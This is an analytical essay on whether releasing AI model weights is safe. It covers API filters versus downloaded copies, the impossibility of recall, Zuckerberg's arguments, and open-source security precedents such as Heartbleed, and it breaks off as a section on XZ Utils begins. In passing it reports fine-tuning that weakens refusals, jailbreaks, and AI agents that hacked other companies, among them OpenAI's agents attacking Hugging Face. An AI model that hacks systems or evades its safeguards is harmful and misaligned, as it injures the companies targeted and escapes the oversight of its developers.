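# Open-weight release as a safety strategy: public scrutiny, distributed defence and the problem of recall

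## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and other people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are closed, while Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are families of open-weight models. Companies publish weights for commercial and scientific reasons, and some also cite safety. Meta argued in a 2024 manifesto that wide release makes AI safer.

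### Running a model and changing it

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them over many rounds, and so predicts the next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training the developer's computers adjust them over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Training is the expensive part, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, but it produces only a set of files. Someone who has those files and the much shorter program that uses them can run the model without having paid for the training.

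Running an open-weight model still takes hardware with enough fast memory to hold all its weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta published in 2024. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, the graphics chip they used as their standard, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000, so the minimum was eight chips at about $200,000, excluding servers and electricity. At the original two bytes per weight, and with room for very long inputs, this rose to twelve chips and $300,000. Many people rent such machines by the hour instead of buying them.

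Two techniques have made large models easier to run. The first rounds each weight to fewer digits, which shrinks the files but loses some quality. The second, called mixture of experts, uses only a fraction of the model's weights for each piece of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The computer must still store all of them, which would take thirty-five H100s at one byte per weight, but it reads far fewer at each step. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-weight model running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

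A home computer can run the smaller open-weight models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, runs on a PC with a single consumer graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Most downloads are of far smaller models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese news article, summarises figures published in summer 2026 by Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. So "anyone can run it" is true of small models, but running the largest takes a few hundred thousand dollars or a rented machine.

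Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a small set of examples. For each example, the developer measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. A hospital might do this to teach a model the format of its discharge letters. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight times what it takes to run the model in its smaller form. Other methods need less memory. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. All of these methods need far less data and computing than the original training, and they work on any behaviour, including a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened that tendency.

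### One request, two routes

Suppose somebody asks a closed model to write software for breaking into a hospital's computers. The request comes from an account, so the company has at least an email address or a payment card. A filter, often a smaller model trained to spot one kind of misuse, can read the request and block it before the main model sees it. Anthropic used a milder safeguard with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model answers queries on some sensitive topics in place of Fable 5. The company tuned the safeguard to be cautious, so it sometimes catches harmless requests, and it is triggered in under 5% of sessions.

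If the request reaches the main model, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If it complies, another filter can check the answer and block it before the user sees it. The company may also log requests. Twenty rewordings of one request from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than any single request, and the company can then slow the account down or close it. Solaiman and colleagues list these controls among the benefits of an API, but they also note that users who send private or proprietary material through one have reason to worry about surveillance.

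If the same person instead downloads an open-weight model and types the same request into a program at home, they don't need an account. No filter checks the request or the answer unless they install one, and any log is on their own disk. The model may still refuse, because its weights carry the effects of its training, but no other safeguard in the sequence remains.

A developer can train safeguards into a model or place them around it, but only the trained-in safeguards are released with the weights. Some companies run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. Meta named seven such hosts for Muse Spark Open at launch. A host can filter and log traffic and ban users, much as Anthropic can, but a customer who dislikes the filters can switch to another host or download the weights.

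Developers who plan to publish weights prepare for this. The model card (the technical description that accompanies a model) for Muse Spark Open mentions extra safety training meant to protect the model when it runs "without system guardrails", as quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). In the same card, Meta recommends that deployers add their own guardrails. Moonshot says it limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro knows by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

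A company that keeps the weights can also give different people different versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The company can also repair its safeguards after launch. In July 2026 Fable 5 returned to service with a new filter against one jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The filter stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Users didn't have to install anything, because Anthropic's servers handle the requests.

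### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but the terms mean different things. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. An open-source licence lets anyone read, change and share that text. Weights are more like the finished program. People can run and alter them, but nobody wrote them or can read them the way they would read code.

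In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information". The data information is the most demanding requirement, because it must describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, completely enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

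The developer need not release all the training data. Some of it may be medical records, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* also cites privacy law, copyright, and rules that let a company train on material it may not redistribute. Some critics wanted all the data published, arguing that anything less compromises transparency and security. The Initiative replied that requiring this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

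Few well-known models meet even the compromise definition. When volunteers tested models against it, those that passed were mostly research projects such as Pythia and OLMo. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2 failed because of missing components, restrictive licences or both. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some developers do release more of their data. Nvidia publishes a substantial part of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). A public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

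Licences vary as well. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which permit nearly anything. Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open includes an acceptable-use policy, a requirement to display the words "Built with Muse", and a separate agreement for companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A licence like this forbids some uses but cannot technically prevent them. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

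The missing training data is the larger gap for anyone who wants to inspect a model. With only the weights, an outsider can run, test and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up which training documents an unwanted behaviour came from.

### Who publishes strong models

Chinese companies have led in releasing open-weight models. The ones people name most often are Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (maker of GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba. In mid-October 2026 Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western ones, excluding two American models released that week. One of the two was Muse Spark Open, which Chen (2026) covered in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, remain closed. The French company Mistral released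 the weights of Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon released those of its Ergo model on December 1.

A model can be closed at first and become open-weight later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on October 23 that the model was available through the company's app and API, and promised the weights by November 4. The company released them that day.

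The best closed models are still months ahead of the best open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had arrived. The leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the lag at a little over four months, and Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In 2024 the research group Epoch AI had found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

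These figures are rough. On a different index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of every other closed model that Willison (2026) lists in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap also varies by skill. Mozilla found open models level with or ahead of closed ones in building web pages but well behind in expert professional work, so a general score is a poor guide to a specific skill such as hacking. The dates also cover only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

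### Looking inside, and taking back

Once the weights are public, anyone can read them, record the numbers that pass between the layers as the model works, and run as many tests as their hardware allows without asking permission. A downloaded copy also stays the same from one test to the next, whereas the provider of an API can change the model behind it without notice. This access is not enough to understand the model, though. The Open Source Initiative contrasts the Linux kernel, which people wrote and other people can read, with language models, whose behaviour develops in training in ways that are often unpredictable and hard to explain.

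No one can recall a model once its weights are released. Recall would mean removing every copy from use, and the developer does not know where the copies are. Deleting the original download page does not affect those copies, or the derivative models that other people have made by modifying, merging or compressing the weights. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Google's terms for the first three generations of its open Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, as Lambert notes, but Google cannot exercise that right over a file on a disconnected computer. For the same reason, a repair reaches a downloaded copy only if the person running it installs the new version.

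## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open weights as a safety measure in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it on July 23, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the text is about what developers and Meta gain from open models, and the safety argument comes near the end.

### The 2024 argument, claim by claim

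Zuckerberg sorts harm into two kinds. Unintentional harm is harm that the people running a model did not want, such as bad medical advice or, in more speculative cases, a model that copies itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to hurt others. His argument then comes down to four claims:

1. Unintentional harm covers most of what people fear from AI, and open models should cause less of it, because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them.
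2. Models learn from information that is already on the internet, so the test for intentional harm should be whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick search would.
3. If AI one day lets individuals devise new kinds of harm, wide deployment will protect society, because governments and large institutions will run similar models on more computing power and so hold attackers in check.
4. Closing the weights would not keep them from hostile states, which would steal them.

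From these he concludes that open-source AI will be safer than the alternatives.

The claim about scrutiny is the most important, since by Zuckerberg's own account it covers most of the catastrophic scenarios, but it has the least support. He states it in a sentence and backs it with the remark that open-source software has historically been more secure for the same reason. His model is Linux, the operating system he opens the essay with. Large companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, and Linux overtook them. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) gives some of the reasons: Linux was free, developers could change its code, and volunteers fixed problems without pay.

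Those volunteers could read the code they were fixing. CJR reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, objected that open release works well for operating systems but that nobody can scrutinise an AI model in the same way. Zuckerberg doesn't address this difference, and he gives no example of a serious flaw that outsiders had found in Llama's weights. He adds that Llama will likely be safer than closed models when people use it with Llama Guard, a separate model that filters requests and answers. That may be true of a careful company's chatbot, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave the filter out.

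The comparison with a search engine is separate from the argument about Linux. It is a narrow version of what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, because a model that only repeats a library book's instructions for making a poison changes little. But a search engine only finds documents, while a model can explain why somebody's attempt failed and what to try next, or write the attacking program itself. Zuckerberg partly concedes this, because his next claim assumes a future in which models turn public information into new harms, and a search engine is the wrong comparison for such models.

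Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next. Once one strong model is public, a slightly stronger one adds only a little to what attackers already have. Every release in a long series could therefore pass the test while the total harm grew.

Zuckerberg supports the balance-of-power claim with an example. He writes that a world where AI is widely deployed is better because "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors", and says Meta protects its social networks this way, using its AI systems to catch attackers who use weaker ones. The example makes the claim look stronger than it is, because Meta owns those networks and can see suspicious activity across them, write the rules and delete an attacker's account. A hospital facing an intruder with a downloaded model has none of these advantages. Zuckerberg also sets the conditions that everyone must have similar generations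 of models and that defenders must have more computing power. Open release helps with the first but doesn't give defenders more computing power.

A model's weights fit on a portable drive, and Zuckerberg thinks most technology companies are far from able to stop a capable foreign intelligence service from stealing them. If he is right, keeping weights closed does not keep a model from China, but it still keeps it from many people who could not steal it. A spy agency that steals a model also has little reason to post it online for its rivals. The threat of theft therefore weakens one reason for keeping weights closed, but does not reduce the worry about criminals and lone attackers. It also gives companies a reason to guard their weights better.

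### A forecast in place of a plan

None of the four claims covers a flaw that somebody discovers after release. Zuckerberg says that before releasing a model, Meta's staff test it, attack it in search of dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the risks they find. He adds that anyone else can test the model once it is out, but he doesn't say what should happen when one of those people finds a flaw. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a corrected version and users install it. Meta can publish corrected weights too, but the old ones still work, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to replace them.

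This gap matters because Zuckerberg's essay relies on the safety argument to justify releasing powerful models openly. He describes a future in which AI raises productivity, speeds up medical research and improves the quality of life, and in which open models bring those benefits to everyone. A plan for making such models safe enough to release would specify who checks them, which results would stop a release and what happens if the checks miss something. Meta's testing is a plan of this kind, but it ends on the day of publication. For the period after that, Zuckerberg offers a forecast that scrutiny and the balance of power will keep open models safer than closed ones. He treats openness as both the way to spread the benefits and the reason spreading them is safe, so his future has no separate stage at which anyone establishes that a model is safe.

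Forecasts like this are sometimes right. Nobody centrally planned the security of Linux, and a supporter could fairly say that no committee would have done as well. But a forecast doesn't make anyone responsible for acting if it turns out to be wrong.

### The allied texts of 2023

Different writers had made each half of Zuckerberg's argument a year earlier. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his manifesto *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could and open-source AI to spread without regulatory barriers, and he warned that talk of AI risk would let large companies form a government-protected cartel. He dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a category error, on the grounds that software has no wants of its own.

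He took misuse more seriously. He proposed enforcing existing laws and having governments and companies use AI to strengthen society's defences in each area of risk, which is close to the balance-of-power claim. But he argued for open source on grounds of competition and access, not public inspection of the models.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published that autumn in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit, rests its safety case entirely on public inspection. Its more than 1,800 signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and the head of the French AI company Mistral, but also people with no models to sell, among them the security expert Bruce Schneier, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the journalist Maria Ressa. The statement acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models and that careless ones can deploy them badly, but says the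 same is true of proprietary technology. It calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" and says experience has shown "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, but it gives no example of this.

That slogan goes further than the signatories' actual proposals. They ask for a range of approaches "from open source to open science": independent research, tools that help regulators monitor large AI systems, and lower barriers for new developers. They also say they disagree among themselves about how open-source AI should be managed and released. A company could do much of what they ask by admitting outside researchers and publishing its test results, without releasing any weights. So the statement is good evidence that many informed people value scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that they see irreversible release as the way to get it.

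### The industry letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By August 3, the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270 signatories and included OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyber and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the industry letter as an attempt to head off American restrictions on open-weight models.

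Most of the letter concerns economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a small firm build on a strong model without paying to train it, and that they keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories admit something Zuckerberg had not admitted in 2024, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

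They then say that governments should not respond by prohibiting open weights. This does not address what a developer should do if it learns, a month after release, that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, a question that someone who opposes a ban might still ask.

The signatories also say that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that thieves can breach closed models, users can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders do not notice. If society depends on a handful of closed models, each is a single point of failure. In their view, open models let many teams look for weaknesses, build safeguards and repair what they find. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. The signatories again cite open-source software as the precedent.

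Part of this argument holds despite the admission about control. Open weights give a real advantage to an organisation that wants a safe model. A bank that runs an open-weight model can repair its own copy the day it learns of a flaw, while a bank that uses a closed model must wait for the supplier and may never hear of the flaw. But a repair protects only the copies whose owners choose to apply it. If the flaw is that the model will help build a weapon when asked in a certain way, the danger comes from people who prefer the unrepaired copy, and the letter proposes no way to make them apply the repair.

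### Zuckerberg's second thoughts, and third

Zuckerberg had meanwhile changed his emphasis. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was now in sight, and he promised to bring a personal version of it to everyone. He also wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

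In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that openness made AI safer. In his letter a year later, he gave danger as a reason to limit openness and didn't explain the change. The two positions are compatible if scrutiny makes ordinary models safer but some models are too dangerous to publish. Somebody would then have to decide which models are too dangerous, and Zuckerberg gave no criterion for that.

Zuckerberg's fullest statement came on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He had raised its themes in the Wall Street Journal two weeks earlier, as the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported. The balance of power, one of four claims in the 2024 manifesto, is now "the foundation of safety", and the other three claims are reduced or absent.

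In the new argument, Zuckerberg writes that human values conflict, so no technical method could align a single system with all of them. Any one superintelligence would have to favour some people over others: "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence." He proposes giving everyone a superintelligence and letting people check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.

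In his thought experiment, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. The argument is persuasive for lawyers, but it relies on a court, which has a judge and rules of procedure and lets the other side answer a bad argument before anyone loses anything. Someone who releases a virus can do harm before anyone else has a chance to respond.

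Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would use it to harden and update all their systems. He again cites open-source software as a precedent and adds a detail that was missing in 2024, that open-source systems are more secure partly because their users can "easily upgrade" to the latest version. Upgrading is the final step of a repair, but he mentions it only for the software that AI would help to protect and doesn't consider whether users of the AI models themselves could upgrade as easily.

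Zuckerberg has also moved away from the idea of equal tools. In 2024 he wanted everyone to have similar generations of models, with defenders ahead only in computing power. Now he expects defenders to have more advanced models "in some cases". He proposes that AI companies give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that its engineers can find and fix weaknesses in important systems early. He would also allow the government some period of advantage in using the most advanced systems. These suggestions are reasonable, but a head start lasts only while the weights stay private, so to that extent he is relying on closed models to make open ones safe.

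He calls for humility about biological and chemical weapons because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered. He would control physical materials, which he thinks are easier to police than knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

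After an open release, however, the developer can adjust only the next model. The model that helped cause the harm stays in circulation, and anyone who reads about the case knows which files to look for.

The essay's account of alignment has a similar difficulty. For Zuckerberg, an aligned agent shares the goals of the person it works for, within certain legal and safety limits. He reasons that people won't trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, somebody will have solved alignment to individuals' interests, and this "should be sufficient" for a safe future. In 2024 the many-eyes claim relied on people examining a model, but it now relies mostly on satisfied customers. People can be happy for years with a product whose faults they can't see, and an agent that behaves well in a billion ordinary tasks may still fail in a situation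 that nobody has tried.

An agent can also serve its owner perfectly while harming other people. Zuckerberg could answer that a fraudster's victim will have an agent too, and that the legal and safety limits still apply. But anyone running an open-weight model can remove those limits.

Zuckerberg is most candid about AI that improves itself. He grants that such a system might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity, outweigh everyone else combined and become the single superintelligence he fears. He thinks a balance could survive if several companies reached this point at about the same time, or if people kept directing the great majority of the world's computing power towards their own goals. Publishing weights would not bring about either condition.

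Zuckerberg makes one proposal that resembles a plan. He says that he should not decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria a model must meet and check each release against them. He doesn't state the criteria. A board is a better safeguard than a forecast because it can stop a release, but it can't recall the weights after they are released.

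### Who gains from each side of the argument

Meta has good commercial reasons to favour open models. CJR pointed out that in 2024 it had no cloud business through which to sell access to Llama, and Zuckerberg wrote that he did not want to depend on another company's platform as he had depended on Apple's. Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta returned to open release in August 2026 partly to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Andreessen is a longtime member of Meta's board, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains when more organisations run their own.

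OpenAI and Anthropic, on the other side, have as much at stake because they make their money from closed models. 杨 reported in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that when the industry letter came out, each was worth close to a trillion dollars and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule against publishing the weights of strong models would protect them from their cheapest competitors.

Zuckerberg's motives are a poor guide to whether he is right about open AI, and some of his critics agree with him. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called him "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed about the importance of open-source AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) takes the same position, though its full headline calls him the last person to trust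 with delivering it.

### Safety as a question of who holds power

In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the main criticism of the 2026 essay. He writes that Zuckerberg tries to redefine AI safety as a matter of how power is distributed, when the problem is whether people can control the systems they are building. Companies were already struggling to contain their most advanced agents, even in tests. Newton finds nothing in the essay about harms that can't be corrected by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made a similar point in comments to Chan and Ortutay. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

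The best reply is that safety also depends on who controls the AI. Suppose engineers solved the technical problem completely, so that a model did exactly what its owner asked. If one company or government owned the only such model, everybody else's safety would depend on that owner's intentions, and no further engineering would help them. Newton himself calls the concentration of AI power terrifying. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others raise.

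A defender of the essay can also use Newton's evidence to support it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them internally and had not published their weights. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and an incident that began inside a closed laboratory gives some support to that worry.

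The reply shows that power matters as well as control. That isn't enough to support the essay, because Zuckerberg wants distributed power to replace control. If a company can't reliably restrain an agent on its own machines, giving the agent to a million people doesn't restrain it. It does mean that no single owner dominates and that more people can notice trouble and respond. Whether they could respond in time depends on the kind of harm. They might well catch a wave of fraud, but they would only start responding to a pandemic after infections had begun.

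It is also unclear how much power the plan in Zuckerberg's essay would give people. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, says that people whose agents run on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licences have access, while Meta keeps the power. "This is home ownership in a company town," he writes, as quoted by Shimabukuro (2026). Most of what Zuckerberg promises is access of this kind, through a free or cheap personal agent that Meta provides. Open-source models are a smaller part of the programme, and he commits to releasing only "some".

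Goertzel's complaint doesn't apply to downloaded weights, because Meta can't switch them off, alter them, take them back or raise their price. But Meta has no access to the copies, so it can't repair them either. A recall power strong enough to withdraw a dangerous model would also let Meta withdraw a harmless one from a customer it disliked. Supporters who value open weights for their independence from the company have to accept that every repair will depend on the user's consent.

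## How public scrutiny works in open-source software

Zuckerberg and the industry letter both cite open-source software as evidence that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The idea is much older than open-weight AI, and its best-known statement is in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* by the programmer Eric Raymond (1997).

### Raymond's claim

Raymond contrasted two ways of building software. In the cathedral model, a small group works in isolation and releases nothing until the software is ready. In the bazaar model, developers publish early and often and take help from anyone who offers it, as Linus Torvalds did with Linux. Raymond tested the bazaar model on a mail program called fetchmail and judged it a success.

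Eric Raymond summed up why public scrutiny works as "Linus's Law": "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote more carefully that with a large enough group of testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Linus Torvalds told him that these are usually two different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

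Raymond was thinking of people who use a program, help to write it and run into its bugs, but an honest user may never run into a security flaw. The computer scientist Roger Needham argued in *Security and open source* that security bugs differ from ordinary ones for a social reason, not a technical one. His example of an ordinary bug was a library (a package of ready-made code) that gets the square root of 2 wrong, which anyone who needs that number is likely to notice. A server that leaks passwords to strangers who send the right request can still do its everyday work perfectly, so somebody has to go looking for the fault.

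Publishing code doesn't mean that anyone reads it. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, quotes an objection from 2000: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" He also cites a study of the operating system OpenBSD, in which half of the flaws present from the start survived at least 2.6 years. Linus's Law also doesn't cover how a fix reaches the people who need it, and it assumes that the helpers mean well.

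### From flaw to cure

A flaw that somebody has found is still dangerous until several other people have acted. The whole repair cycle runs like this:

1. Someone looks. It may be a volunteer who relies on the program, a company's security team, an academic who wants a publication or a hunter who wants a reward. Attackers look too.
2. Someone finds the flaw, by reading the code, by luck, or with a tool that sends a program odd inputs and watches how it reacts.
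3. The finder reports it. Honest finders usually tell the program's maintainers in private and leave them some time before going public. An attacker tells nobody, or sells it.
4. The maintainers write a fix and test it, because a patch can bring in new flaws.
5. Distributors pass it on. Debian and Red Hat, for example, bundle thousands of programs into versions of Linux and send out updates.
6. Users install it, though some wait, because an update can break a system that works.

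Any of these people may have reasons to do nothing. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes a company that spent its entire notice period arguing about which department was to blame. It also cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it before users install the fix. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that disclosure might do net harm, because a typical program has so many flaws that removing one hardly makes it safer, while every unpatched copy becomes easy to attack. His argument depends on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw on their own. The OpenBSD evidence counts against that assumption, as does Heartbleed, which two teams found independently within two weeks of each other.

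### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still connected. The computer sends a short message and states how long it is, and the other machine sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a few bytes, say that there were 64,000, and receive them back along with whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret encryption keys. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked.

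According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), a German graduate student working as an unpaid volunteer made the mistake that caused the Heartbleed bug in 2011, and a British consultant approved the code. The code went into OpenSSL on December 31, 2011, and into a public release on March 14, 2012. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the bug left 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular open to attack.

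Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw on March 21, 2014, and Google repaired its own servers that day. Google told the OpenSSL team on April 1. A day later the security firm Codenomicon found the same flaw independently. OpenSSL released a corrected version on April 7, just over two years after the faulty one. The correction added a check that discards any message whose stated length is too large.

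Durumeric and colleagues found that all of the vulnerable sites in the top 500 had installed the fix within 48 hours. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and almost two months after the announcement 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Attacks from almost 700 sources began within a day of the announcement. The researchers found no earlier attacks in traffic recorded at four sites, although the attack left no trace in a server's own logs.

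Installing the new version was also not enough. An attacker who had already copied a server's secret key could keep using it, so the owner needed a new key and a new certificate, the file used to verify a site's identity. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

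Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, explained in eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* that it typically received $2,000 a year in donations before Heartbleed. According to an essay in ACM Queue, that was enough to pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, while OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code. The bad publicity brought in another $9,000 in small donations and then much larger sums from industry. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced on May 29 that a new fund, backed by companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit of the code. But many other projects still had no such support, according to the ACM Queue essay.

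Heartbleed is strong evidence against the simple version of the many-eyes claim. The code was public, important and short enough to understand in an afternoon, yet nobody reported the mistake for two years. Schneier writes that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL and none took the time to review the code after its release. This may be slightly overstated, since people had found other flaws in OpenSSL and the project had been documenting vulnerabilities since 2001. But if experts did review the code and missed Heartbleed, that is even worse for the many-eyes claim.

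The case supports a more modest claim, that openness lets competent outsiders find and repair flaws without permission. Mehta didn't work for OpenSSL, and Google didn't have to wait for OpenSSL before protecting its own servers. However, both teams that found the flaw were professionals, and open code may have mattered little to one of them. According to Codenomicon's page *The Heartbleed Bug*, its engineers found the flaw while improving a product that automatically tests running systems. Such a product can also test closed software.

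### XZ Utils

Heartbleed was an accident. Ten years later somebody used the openness of a project to plant a flaw in it on purpose.

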